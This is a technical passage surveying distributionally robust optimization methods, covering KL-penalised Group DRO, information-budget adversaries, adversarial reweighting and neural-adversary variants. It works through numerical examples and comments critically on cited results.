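Take four groups with average losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, a uniform prior and λ = 0.3. The exponentials of the losses divided by 0.3 are 1.40, 1.95, 3.79 and 28.03, which sum to 35.17. Dividing by the sum gives shares of 0.04, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.80. The divergence from the prior is 0.68 nats, and the robust loss, meaning the average under these shares, is 0.86. Subtracting the penalty of 0.3 × 0.68 leaves 0.65, which is also what the log-mean-exp formula gives. Other values of λ trace the path from equal shares to ordinary Group DRO:

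| λ | Share of the worst group | KL from the prior, nats | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 25% | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| near 0 | 100% | 1.39 | 1.00 |

Exponential weights never reach zero, so even the easiest group keeps 4% of the weight at λ = 0.3. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) object that this puts adversarial weight on groups that are not persistently hard. They fine-tuned language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. Standard Group DRO lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the main labels by an average of 1.9 points on the three smaller Llama models. Their alternative, which can set a group's weight to zero, improved the average label F1 over standard DRO by 2.2 points. It also smooths the group losses over time and never downweights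 easy groups, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of zero weights.

### The prior over groups

With a budget of zero, a uniform prior over groups gives ERM only if the groups are equally large. On Waterbirds, it would give the 56 waterbirds on land a quarter of the total weight before the adversary changed anything, and moving all the weight to them would take log 4, or 2 bits. If the prior instead equals the groups' shares of the training data, a budget of zero gives ERM, but moving all the weight to those 56 images takes 6.4 bits, the same as in a KL ball. The uniform prior thus favours small groups, which may be what the designer wants.

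The reference distribution can also be a forecast. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) allows a divergence ball around any target distribution over groups, so a hospital could centre the ball on the mix of patients it expects.

*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) also allows any prior but scales the payoffs differently. Each group's payoff is its total loss multiplied by the number of groups and divided by the total number of examples, so a uniform prior reproduces ERM. The drawback is that large groups have large payoffs even when they are easy. Waterbirds on land would need an average loss 62 times that of landbirds on land to have the same payoff.

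Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, call this frequency bias and use average losses to avoid it. They apply exponential weights to reasoning problems for language models, grouped by how often the model has recently solved each one, so no one has to label the groups. Across three model sizes, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher in relative terms than with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. But a group of rarely solved problems can contain both hard problems and problems with a wrong answer key, and giving both more weight is the weakness of limits based on loss.

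### KL-penalised Group DRO in speech and CT

Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, use the penalty where the groups are tasks. Their speech model learns from unlabelled audio by predicting codes, determined by a random codebook, for masked stretches of sound. They train with four codebooks, treat each as a group, and penalise divergence from equal weights. After fine-tuning, the average word error rate over five languages was 8.4% at λ = 1, 8.6% at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, and 9.1% at λ = 0, which puts all the weight on the hardest codebook. Equal weights gave 8.9%.

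They also list the weights at one arbitrary training step. The losses ranged from 3.41 to 3.58 and the weights from 0.234 to 0.278. The weights match the exponential formula for λ = 1 to within 0.0001, and their divergence was only 0.0025 nats. If the weights stayed this close to equal throughout training, it is a little surprising that they lowered the error rate by half a point, and repeated runs would help to rule out chance.

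*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda et al., 2026) applies the penalty to chest scans. In one task, the model detects COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals, and each hospital is a group. On validation data, a penalty strength of 0.5 raised the average F1 score from 0.817 without a penalty to 0.835, but a strength of 0.3 lowered it to 0.726. Focal loss, a standard method that upweights poorly predicted examples and ignores groups, scored 0.827. The other task has eight groups based on gender and diagnosis, including women with squamous cell carcinoma, who account for 5 of the 734 training scans. F1 for these women was 0.53 without a penalty and 0.64 at a strength of 0.5, but it was 0.33 at 0.1, 0.38 at 0.3 and 0.32 at 1.0.

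The published equations may explain why these jumps show no clear trend. The formula that updates the group weights leaves out the KL term. The term appears only in the network's loss, where its gradient is zero because the weights do not depend on the network's parameters. If the code follows the equations, the penalty strength does not affect training, and the differences are variation between runs. The results are therefore poor evidence about the KL penalty, although they may still be useful evidence about Group DRO.

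The weight update also favors groups that appear in more batches, because it counts a group's loss as zero whenever the group is missing from a batch. With random batches of 8 scans, the 5-scan group would appear in about 5% of batches, and the group of 125 scans of women with adenocarcinoma in 78%. If the two groups had equal losses, the log of the larger group's weight would grow about 15 times as fast, before rescaling.

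### Functions of features and description length

All of these menus require known groups or use the losses to form them. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* instead aims for a menu of functions of features, such as "the background is water" or "the photograph is dark". Such a function gives the same weight to all examples that share the feature, whatever their losses. The adversary still prefers functions with a high reweighted loss, but it cannot single out an individual example because its loss is high.

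For this set of functions, the KL bound limits the description length of the adversary's choice. An efficient code uses shorter messages for more probable functions, with about log₂(1/π(w)) bits for the function w. This is also the divergence, in bits, when δ puts all its probability on w. A less specific choice has a smaller divergence. If the prior is uniform over 1,000 features and 8 of them detect water equally well, spreading δ evenly over those 8 gives a divergence of log₂(1,000/8), or about 7 bits, compared with about 10 bits for choosing one.

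The minimum description length principle in statistics favours explanations with short encodings. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* uses it to interpret KL(δ‖π) as the extra length needed to describe a departure from the prior, hence the word "bitrate". Other divergences do not have this interpretation. Putting all the weight on one of K equally likely options gives a KL divergence of log K but a χ² divergence of K − 1. For 1,000 features, these are 6.9 and 999. Hu and colleagues note the same difference for weights on categories, where KL lets the adversary concentrate on a few and χ² makes this hard. They conclude that the choice of divergence should depend on how concentrated the designer expects the shift to be.

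The features do not have to form a finite list. In an example in the paper's appendix, the adversary is linear in a vector of features, with parameters v, and the prior density is proportional to exp(−‖v‖²). If δ has the same bell shape but is centred on v, then KL(δ‖π) = ‖v‖², up to a constant in the paper's version, so the budget limits the norm of v.

This means that a group with a wide margin requires only a small KL divergence. Suppose a sigmoid turns the linear score into a weight between 0 and 1, and v should give a weight of at least 0.95 on one side of a boundary and at most 0.05 on the other. The score then has to reach 3 at the points closest to the boundary. If these points are at a distance of 1, the norm must be 3 and the KL divergence is 9 nats, or 13 bits. At a distance of 3, it is 1 nat. Under this prior, a group that differs from the rest in one prominent feature is therefore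 simpler than one with an intricate boundary.

### Counting bits for the 1,000 points

Of the 1,000 points in the earlier example, 50 are minority points with loss 1.5 and 100 are mislabelled points with loss 2.5. If the menu contains 1,000 equally likely features and one of them selects exactly the minority points, picking that feature takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10.

If the menu instead contains every set of 100 points, with equal probability, it has about 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ entries, and naming the set of mislabelled points takes 464 bits. The minority takes few bits to name only because the original menu has an entry for it. If no feature described the minority, naming its exact set of 50 points would take 282 bits.

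Suppose each of the other 999 features selects a representative mixture of the data, with an average loss of 0.41. In the KL ball, a budget of 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) was enough for the adversary to put all the weight on the mislabelled points. With the same budget here, it puts 43% of its probability on the minority feature and spreads the rest over the other features, so the minority gets 46% of the total weight and the mislabelled points get 6%. With 6.9 nats (10 bits), the adversary can put all the weight on the minority. The minority's share never exceeded 33% under CVaR or about 9.5% in the KL ball.

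Real features would not all be representative. A random feature covering 100 points would include 10 mislabelled points on average, but among 999 such features, the one with the most would include about 20. Its average loss would be around 0.64, far below the minority's 1.5, so the adversary would still prefer the minority feature.

The budget also gives a general bound on how much probability the adversary can put on any part of the menu. Let S be a set of reweighting functions with prior probability π(S). The derivation uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) states for any function f:

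E_δ[f] ≤ KL(δ‖π) + log E_π[exp(f)]

Let f equal log(1/π(S)) on S and zero elsewhere. The left side is then δ(S) log(1/π(S)). On the right, the functions in S contribute π(S) × 1/π(S) = 1 to the average of exp(f), and the others contribute 1 − π(S), so the average is less than 2. Hence

δ(S) ≤ (γ + log 2) / log(1/π(S))

In bits, the numerator is the budget plus one, and the denominator is the number of bits needed to describe S. With a budget of 20 bits and a choice among all 100-point sets, the adversary picks exactly the mislabelled points with probability at most 21/464, or 4.5%.

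### What a small budget can still do

A low probability of picking exactly the mislabelled points does not keep the adversary from picking many of them. Under the uniform prior on 100-point sets, the average set contains 10. An adversary that wants to include as many as possible will weight each set in proportion to exp(sX), where X is the number of mislabelled points in the set and s is positive. By the dual formula, the highest expected number it can reach is

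min over s > 0 of [ γ + log E_π exp(sX) ] / s

where X has a hypergeometric distribution under the prior. For a budget of 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, the minimum is at about s = 1.46 and equals 27.3. The expected number of mislabelled points thus rises from 10 to about 27, although 20 bits is less than a twentieth of what it takes to name all 100. Even 10 bits would raise it to about 22.

An informal way to understand this is that 20 bits let the adversary choose among about a million random sets, and the best of a million such sets happens to contain about 26 mislabelled points. The bound on δ(S) allows for this, because it weakens quickly as S becomes less specific:

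| Sets of 100 points with | Bits needed to describe S | Bound on δ(S) with 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| all 100 mislabelled points | 464 | 4.5% |
| at least 50 | 94 | 22% |
| at least 27 | 22 | 94% |

A small budget is therefore not enough by itself, because with this menu the adversary can still give mislabelled points 2.7 times their ordinary share of the weight. The feature menu did better because it contained a real group with a high average loss and few sets that had, by chance, a high share of mislabelled points. It also relied on the assumption that no feature marks the mislabelled points, which may be false for real labelling errors.

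### The simple-group assumption

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* calls its central assumption simple group shift. It has several parts that can fail separately.

The paper starts with the group shift from the first section, for a finite number of disjoint groups that all occur in the training data. It uses the smallest set of groups that can describe the shift, so groups whose shares change by the same factor merge into one. Between the training and test sets of Waterbirds, the shares of the two rare groups are multiplied by 10.1 and 9.5, and those of the two common groups by 0.53 and 0.50. If the factors within each pair were equal, the shift would involve only two groups, birds on their usual background and birds on the other background.

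Next, the paper requires that, for some prior π and some small budget γ*, the reweighting function that turns the training distribution into the test distribution lies in 𝒲(γ*). It then restates this as a condition on every group, that the function equal to 1 on the group and 0 elsewhere lies in this class. It calls a group that meets this condition simple. The restatement is stronger, because a mild shift can be within the budget even if its groups are not. For example, with a uniform prior over four known groups, a test set with four equal groups needs no budget, but singling out any one group takes 2 bits.

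If the reweighting functions take values from 0 to 1, a group is simple if and only if the prior gives a total probability of at least exp(−γ*) to the functions that select it, meaning those that equal 1 throughout the group and 0 outside it. This is because an average of reweighting functions can select a group only if almost every function in the average does. The δ with the smallest divergence from the prior is then the prior restricted to the functions that select the group, and its divergence is the log of one over their total prior probability. A linear adversary with a sigmoid output never produces weights of exactly 0 or 1, so no group meets the condition exactly, and in practice it has to hold approximately.

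The phrase "for some prior" makes the assumption almost empty until someone fixes the prior, because for any shift, a prior concentrated on the right reweighting function makes γ* = 0. The substantive assumption is that the shifts that matter require only a small KL divergence from the prior the designer actually uses. A group's simplicity depends on that prior, so a group that is simple under a prior over functions of image background may be very complex under a prior over functions of colour histograms.

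The minimum-description-length argument is stronger once the prior is fixed. Since probabilities sum to 1, at most 2²⁰ (about a million) of the 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ sets of 100 points in the example can be simple under a 20-bit budget. A designer who expects shifts along features such as background or lighting can reserve the short descriptions for those shifts. The paper adds that, because neural networks tend to rely on simple features, a simple feature should often separate the groups on which they fail from the rest of the data. In Waterbirds, the background does this within each class of bird. This is a good reason to look for simple groups first, but some important groups may not be simple.

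The method also needs the mislabelled examples not to form a simple group. The paper presents this together with its assumption, but it does not follow from that assumption, which concerns only the groups in the test distribution. The counting argument supports it when errors are random. If 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong at random and the prior was fixed beforehand, the chance that the exact set of errors is among the million simple groups is at most 2²⁰/2⁴⁶⁴. The argument does not cover errors that follow a feature, such as one annotator mislabelling all the dark photographs.

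The user must choose a budget γ without knowing γ*. If γ is too small, the adversary can move only part of the weight to the group that matters. If it is too large, the adversary can also upweight groups that will never be more common at test time, and the learner may lose accuracy by preparing for them.

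## Limiting the adversary by its function class

A simpler way to limit the adversary is to restrict the kind of function it can compute, for example to linear functions of the inputs or to the outputs of a small neural network. This needs no prior, and the adversary can use any function in the class but none outside it. Under an information budget, by contrast, putting all the probability on a function w uses log(1/π(w)) of the budget.

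### Membership and price

For a finite class, the class limit is a special case of the budget. If the prior is uniform over K functions, a budget of log K or more lets the adversary put all its probability on any one function, so only the class still limits it. A smaller budget forces the adversary to spread its probability over several functions, which a class limit cannot do. In the 1,000-point example, where one of 1,000 features selects the minority, a class limit lets the adversary give the minority all the weight, compared with 46% under a budget of 2.3 nats.

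An uneven prior adds a second difference, because the KL limit then restricts some groups more than others. Under the bell-shaped prior over linear functions, a group with a margin of 1 required 9 nats of KL divergence, while a group with a margin of 3 required 1 nat. The class of all linear functions contains both groups, so limiting the adversary to that class doesn't distinguish between them. A designer could cap the norm to exclude narrow margins, but each function would still be either allowed or forbidden.

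### Subgroups with bounded VC dimension

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use a function class to decide which groups a classifier should treat fairly. They note that an imperfect classifier can't be fair to every possible subgroup, because it is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies, which is exactly the set an unconstrained adversary in DRO picks. They therefore consider only subgroups that some function in a class 𝒢 can define from protected attributes such as race and gender.

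The class 𝒢 may be infinite as long as its VC dimension is bounded. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the functions in the class can split in every possible way. For linear thresholds on d attributes, it is d + 1. With m examples, the sampling error in the measured unfairness is at most on the order of √((VC(ℋ) + VC(𝒢)) log m / m) for all subgroups at once, where ℋ is the class of classifiers.

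Training is again a game in which the second player looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. For false positives, the violation is the gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the subgroup's share of the data. A gap of 50 points in a 1% subgroup therefore counts the same as a gap of 1 point in half the population. This protects against chance findings in tiny groups, but it would also give little weight to errors on the 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO compares each group's average loss, so it doesn't discount small groups.

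The second player may be unable to find its best move even when the class is small. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, even for linear thresholds and for conjunctions such as "black and female". In practice, they used fast regression methods to search for subgroups. On a dataset about communities and crime, they trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across all subgroups that a linear threshold on 18 protected attributes can define.

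### Adversarially Reweighted Learning

That approach requires someone to record the protected attributes. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, give the adversary only the ordinary inputs x and the label y. They call a group computationally identifiable if some function in a given family equals 1 on its members and 0 on everyone else. They hypothesize that protected groups correlate with x and y, so an adversary that looks for identifiable regions of high loss will often find those groups.

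The adversary in Adversarially Reweighted Learning (ARL) is a network f(x, y) with a sigmoid output between 0 and 1. It could be deep, but a linear one worked best on the small datasets in the experiments. The learner has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and the two networks train in alternation. Example i gets the weight

1 + n f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

The 1 ensures that every example contributes to the loss. These weights average 2, and halving them gives

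wᵢ = ½ + ½ f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / f̄

where f̄ is the average of f over the data. ARL thus limits the amount of reweighting as well as its shape, because the adversary controls only half of the total weight. If f selected exactly the minority in the 1,000-point example, the minority would get 52.5% of the weight.

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three datasets: Adult (predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000), LSAC (whether a law student passes the bar exam) and COMPAS (whether an offender is arrested again within two years). They removed race and sex from the inputs and used them only to evaluate the results. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and compared ARL against loss-based DRO with a χ² ball, tuned for overall AUC.

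| Dataset | Groups measured | ERM | Loss-based DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | lowest AUC of any group | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Adult | smallest group | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | lowest AUC of any group | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| LSAC | smallest group | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | lowest AUC of any group | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS | smallest group | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.785 |

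ARL's largest gain over ERM was for the smallest group in Adult, but loss-based DRO achieved most of that gain too. The function class matters more on the other two datasets, where loss-based DRO did much worse than ERM and ARL stayed close to ERM.

Much of the gain on Adult probably comes from correcting for class imbalance. Only 23% of its examples are positive, and the adversary gave all of them high weights, including those that the learner classified correctly. Fixed weights inversely proportional to the size of each race and sex group raised the smallest group's AUC only to 0.883, while fixed weights that also accounted for the label raised it to 0.932. An adversary given only race and sex reached 0.879, and one also given the label reached 0.907.

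The paper attributes the weak result on COMPAS to noisy labels and to groups that are hard to identify. A linear model predicted race from x and y with an accuracy of 0.61 on COMPAS, 0.90 on Adult and 0.94 on LSAC. These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing each group's share of the data, since always guessing "white" would score 0.90 in a dataset that is 90% white.

More expressive adversaries can target finer regions, but Lahoti and colleagues warn that they may overfit to outliers. Even the linear adversary gave limited protection against noise. When the researchers flipped random labels in Adult, ARL and loss-based DRO performed almost identically until 20% of the labels were wrong. The performance of loss-based DRO, which they had set to protect any group of at least 20%, then fell sharply, and ARL also got worse with noise.

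One likely reason is that, in an imbalanced dataset, the label is a simple feature that helps predict which examples are mislabelled. If 23% of the true labels are positive and 20% of all labels flip at random, about 46% of the examples labelled positive are wrong, but only 7% of those labelled negative. An adversary that upweights the examples labelled positive therefore also upweights wrong labels, even though it cannot identify them individually.

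ARL also reweights even when there may be no group to protect. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes an adversarial reweighting method that leaves all weights equal if no region shows a significant risk of unfairness.

### Smooth functions of the inputs

An adversary has a harder time singling out mislabeled examples when its weights cannot depend on the label. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) lets the weights depend only on the input x. Examples with the same input then share a weight, so the adversary can respond only to the expected loss at that input. For groups that make up at least a fraction α of the population, the objective becomes the CVaR of these expected losses.

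They illustrate the difference with a line through the origin, fitted to data in which 15% of the points lie on the left and 85% on the right. The right-hand points are very noisy. ERM gives a slope of 1, with an average loss of 1 on the left and 0.80 on the right. An adversary that uses observed losses selects mostly noisy points on the right, while one that uses expected losses ignores the noise.

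In most datasets, however, every input is unique, so an arbitrary function of x can still single out any example. Duchi and colleagues therefore require the weights to be smooth. In the simplest version, the weights of two examples may differ by at most L times the distance between their inputs. Setting L = 0 gives ERM, and an infinite L gives ordinary loss-based DRO. Suppose a mislabelled point with a loss of 2.5 sits so close to nine correctly labelled points, each with a loss of 0.1, that all ten get nearly the same weight. Their average loss is 0.34, so the adversary gains more by upweighting a minority with a loss of 1.5.

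This depends on having close neighbours, which become rare as the number of inputs d grows. With n examples, the paper's guarantee has an error of order n^(−1/(d+1)) at best, so with 10 inputs, halving the error bound takes about 2,000 times as much data. In simulations, however, the method was substantially better than ERM and loss-based DRO on the worst 5% of the population with as few as 500 examples and up to 10 inputs, and it beat both with more than 1,000 examples and 50 inputs.

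*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* argues that the smooth class still lets the adversary reweight mislabelled and hard examples. This seems right for images if distance is measured in pixels, because two photographs of the same species can be far apart. The smooth-class method also assumes that the distribution of labels given the inputs is the same in every group. Duchi and colleagues relax this assumption by adding to the smooth weights a bounded term that can depend on unmeasured variables.

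### Parametric DRO

ARL's formula fixes how much weight the adversary controls. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) makes this amount adjustable by combining a neural adversary with a KL penalty. The adversary in Parametric DRO (P-DRO), the paper's method, is a generative model, such as a language model for text, that assigns a probability to each example. The designer first fits it to the training data. The learner then trains on the real examples, each weighted by the ratio of the adversary's current probability to its initial one.

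Training a good generative model is expensive, and for images it proved too slow. The successor, RP-DRO, which Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) describe in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, models the weight directly. A network computes a score f(x, y), and the weight is proportional to exp(f(x, y)). The adversary maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ − λ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ, subject to (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

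The second term is λ times the KL divergence between the reweighted data and the training data. The constraint is necessary because the adversary could otherwise raise its payoff by making every weight larger. Computing the average over the whole dataset at each step would be slow, so RP-DRO normalises within each batch:

wᵢ = B exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

where B is the batch size. A batch of one always gives a weight of 1, which is ERM. Small batches also often miss a small group altogether. With a 5% group, 81% of batches of 4 contain none of its members, compared with 4% of batches of 64. In one test, worst-group accuracy was 37.5% with batches of 4 and 44.2% with batches of 64.

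The architecture of f limits the shape of the reweighting, and the KL term limits its amount. The algebra from the previous section makes this precise. Let Q be the reweighted data and let Q* weight each example in proportion to exp(ℓᵢ/λ), as a KL ball does. The adversary's objective then equals

λ log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) ) − λ KL(Q‖Q*)

The adversary's optimum is therefore the distribution closest to Q* among those its network can produce. The penalty λ determines how concentrated Q* is, and the architecture determines how closely Q can match it.

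In the 1,000-point example with λ = 0.5, an adversary that can compute anything gives 88% of the weight to the mislabelled points and 6% to the minority. If f can depend only on a feature that marks the minority, the mislabelled points get 7% and the minority gets 34%. At λ = 0.1, the unrestricted adversary gives nearly all the weight to the mislabelled points, while the restricted one gives nearly all of it to the minority.

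Unlike an information budget, this KL term compares distributions over the data, so the divergence needed to single out a group depends only on the group's size, as in a KL ball. The group's complexity matters only insofar as it affects how well the network can represent the group.

### Results with neural adversaries

Both papers use BiasedSST, a set of film reviews for the learner to classify as positive or negative. Michel and colleagues added "so," to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. FDCL18 consists of tweets with labels such as hateful or abusive, grouped by label and by the dialect that a separate classifier detected. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Only Group DRO used group labels.

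| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 19.6 | 68.3 | 40.3 |
| CVaR | 24.4 | 11.2 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| KL ball | 28.1 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 43.3 |
| P-DRO | 35.0 | 30.3 | not run | not run |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 | 53.5 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Group DRO | 67.7 | 55.2 | 85.6 | 89.2 |

RP-DRO did best among the methods without group labels, but its lead over the KL ball on Waterbirds was smaller than its standard deviation of 3.0 points over five runs. It also lowered average accuracy, from 95.1% to 86.6% on BiasedSST and from 81.6% to 76.6% on FDCL18.

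Part of P-DRO's advantage comes from how it selects a model. It saves adversaries during training, discards those with an estimated divergence above log 10, and keeps the learner whose worst loss against the rest is lowest. When Michel and colleagues instead selected models on FDCL18 using group labels on the validation set, P-DRO's lead over the KL ball shrank from 12.7 points to 4.5 (47.6% versus 43.1%).

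More direct evidence suggests that the architecture steers the adversary toward groups. Positive reviews with "so" make up 2.5% of BiasedSST. Early in training, they made up 26% of the top tenth of validation reviews by RP-DRO weight, compared with 9% of the top tenth by loss. In a separate test, Michel and colleagues replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones. Average accuracy fell by about 20 points with the loss-based methods and by about 5 with RP-DRO.

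This robustness is a little puzzling, because a large network should be able to memorise the mislabelled examples and come close to Q*. The paper attributes this to the adversary and the learner updating at the same time, so that the adversary never gets that far. In a toy problem with a linear learner, giving the adversary extra steps between the learner's updates lowered worst-group accuracy, with bigger drops for larger adversaries. But training also became unstable with a linear adversary, so memorisation cannot be the only cause.

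Adversary size had a similar effect in P-DRO. Replacing the transformer adversary with a small recurrent network raised worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST from 35.0% to 43.7%, even though the small network modeled the text much less accurately. The effective limit on a neural adversary therefore depends on its size and training schedule as well as on what it could represent in principle.

### The exclusive-or of two attributes

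An exclusive-or group contains the examples that have exactly one of two attributes. Kearns and colleagues use such a group to show why checking one attribute at a time is not enough. Suppose a population is divided evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts 50% of each race and 50% of each gender, but all black men and no black women.

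To make the high-loss examples a minority, suppose two attributes a and b, each 0 or 1, agree in 95% of examples. The cells (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) each hold 2.5% of examples and have a loss of 1, while the other two cells each hold 47.5% and have a loss of 0. The average loss is 0.05 for either value of a and for either value of b, so grouping by either attribute alone does not reveal the high-loss cells. BiasedSST is close to this case, with the label and the word "so" as the attributes.

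A linear adversary cannot select all of this minority. For any linear score s, s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1), so the score cannot be high in both minority cells and low in both majority cells. The adversary can select one minority cell, which already gives the highest possible average loss, and switch to the other once the learner improves. But starting from equal weights, a small change in either coefficient does not change the payoff, so gradient training has no initial direction to follow. ARL's linear adversary has this problem on data like BiasedSST, because the label is only another input to its score.

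A network with a hidden layer can compute the exclusive-or. RP-DRO's adversary on BiasedSST had this capacity, yet the ten reviews it weighted most at the early stage were all positive reviews with "so", from a single cell. The KL penalty does not discourage weighting the whole minority instead. Moving all the weight to the whole minority gives a KL divergence of 3.0 nats, while moving it all to one cell gives log 40, or 3.7 nats, because the cell is smaller.

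Among the subgroup classes of Kearns and colleagues, conjunctions can define each cell but not the union of the two. Linear thresholds can define that union if the product ab is added as an input. With 18 attributes, adding all 153 products raises the VC dimension from 19 to at most 172, so it takes about nine times as much data to keep the subgroup class's part of the sampling error constant.

Under a smoothness limit, by contrast, the exclusive-or is no harder to represent than a single attribute. If the four cells are the corners of a unit square, a weight that goes from 0 to 1 between neighbouring corners requires L = 1 in either case. Smoothness is less suitable for images. If pixel distance depends mostly on the background, a smooth adversary has to give similar weights to all birds on land, and only 1.6% of those in the Waterbirds training set are waterbirds.

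With an information budget, the outcome depends on the prior. If the prior covers only functions of single attributes, the adversary gains nothing, because every mixture of these functions leaves the average loss at 0.05. The designer can instead give half the prior probability to 1,000 single features and half to the exclusive-ors of all 499,500 pairs. Selecting a single feature then takes 11 bits and selecting an exclusive-or takes 20. A function class must either exclude the pairs or admit them without requiring extra bits to select them.

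Admitting them lets the adversary select more mislabelled points by chance, though not many more in this case. If each function selected a random half of the 1,000 points, the best of 1,000 functions would include about 65 of the 100 mislabelled points, and the best of 499,500 would include about 72.

A group can be described more simply when one of the attributes is the label. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* assumes that groups are simple once the label is known. On BiasedSST, an adversary with a separate function for each label needs only one feature, whether the review begins with "so". It upweights positive reviews that begin with "so" and negative reviews that do not.

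## How the bound is implemented in training

Searching over all probability distributions on reweighting functions is impractical. BR-DRO, the training method in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, therefore replaces the distribution δ with one small network that computes the weights, and the information budget γ with a penalty on that network. One version passes the adversary's input through a noisy code and penalises the information in the code. The other penalises the size of the adversary's parameters. The parameter penalty is fairly close to the definition of the bound. The code penalty counts bits per example rather than the bits needed to describe a reweighting function.

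### One round of training

The learner consists of a feature network, which turns an image x into a vector f(x), and a final layer, which turns that vector into a predicted label. In the ResNet-50 used for images, f(x) has 2,048 entries. The adversary takes f(x) and the recorded label y and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. It has separate parameters for each label, so on Waterbirds one network weights the landbirds and another weights the waterbirds. Using the learner's features keeps the adversary small. The paper justifies this choice with evidence, including work by Kirichenko and colleagues, that retraining the last layer is enough for robustness.

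With v for the adversary's parameters, the adversary maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − η) w(f(xᵢ), yᵢ; v) − β × penalty

The first term multiplies each example's weight by its loss minus a threshold η, so weight raises the objective when the loss is above η and lowers it when the loss is below. With no penalty, an adversary that could compute any function would output 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, which is the threshold form of CVaR. In BR-DRO, a small network makes this yes-or-no decision from the example's features and label, without access to its loss. The second term is the penalty, and β sets its strength.

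In each round of the paper's algorithm, the learner first takes a gradient step that lowers w(f(x), y) ℓ, using the weights from the adversary's previous update. The adversary then takes a gradient step that raises its own objective, with the features held fixed. After the last round, the algorithm returns the average of each player's parameters over all rounds.

The published update does not force the weights to average 1. If the adversary gave every example a weight of 0.05, the learner would be doing empirical risk minimization (ERM) with a learning rate one twentieth as large.

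### Setting the threshold by rank

The paper sets η at the loss that separates the highest-loss fraction of the examples from the rest. On Waterbirds this fraction is 5%, or 240 images, which happens to be the combined size of the two rare groups.

A threshold set by rank suits an adversary that can select any example, but it can be too high for a restricted one. In the earlier example of 1,000 points, 50 are minority points with a loss of 1.5, 100 are mislabelled points with a loss of 2.5, and 850 are majority points with a loss of 0.1. Suppose the adversary can distinguish the minority from the other 950 points but cannot distinguish the mislabelled points from the majority. A top fraction of 10% puts η between 1.5 and 2.5. The minority's loss does not exceed this, so the adversary does best by giving every point a weight of zero.

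The CVaR formula would choose a much lower threshold for this adversary. The other 950 points have an average loss of 0.35, so at α = 0.1 the formula minimises

η + 10 × [0.05 max(0, 1.5 − η) + 0.95 max(0, 0.35 − η)]

and the minimum is at η = 0.35, where the minority gets full weight. Mislabelled points can therefore weaken BR-DRO by raising the threshold, even if the adversary has no way to find them. With the wrong labels removed, the top 10% would include some majority points, η would fall to 0.1, and the problem would disappear.

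### The information-bottleneck version

The noisy code comes from a method for training classifiers. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, train a network to compress each input into a random code z that predicts the label while revealing little else about the input. The measure of what the code reveals is the mutual information I(X; Z), which is the average KL divergence between the code's distribution for one input, p(z|x), and its distribution over all inputs, p(z). Since p(z) is hard to compute, they substitute a fixed distribution r(z), a standard Gaussian. The average divergence from r satisfies

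average of KL(p(z|x)‖r) = I(X; Z) + KL(p(z)‖r)

so the penalty is never smaller than the mutual information.

In BR-DRO, the adversary's first layer turns f(x) into d means μⱼ and d variances σⱼ². The adversary draws z from the Gaussian with those means and variances, and an output layer with a sigmoid turns z into the weight. The penalty is the average over the training examples of

KL(p(z|x)‖N(0, I)) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

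The penalty is zero if every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. The code is then drawn from the same noise distribution for every example, so all examples with the same label have the same expected weight. To weight them differently, the adversary has to move the means apart or reduce the noise, and either change increases the penalty. The paper uses this penalty in the hope that a code that can carry little information will keep a few underlying factors, such as the background, and that the weight will be a simple function of them.

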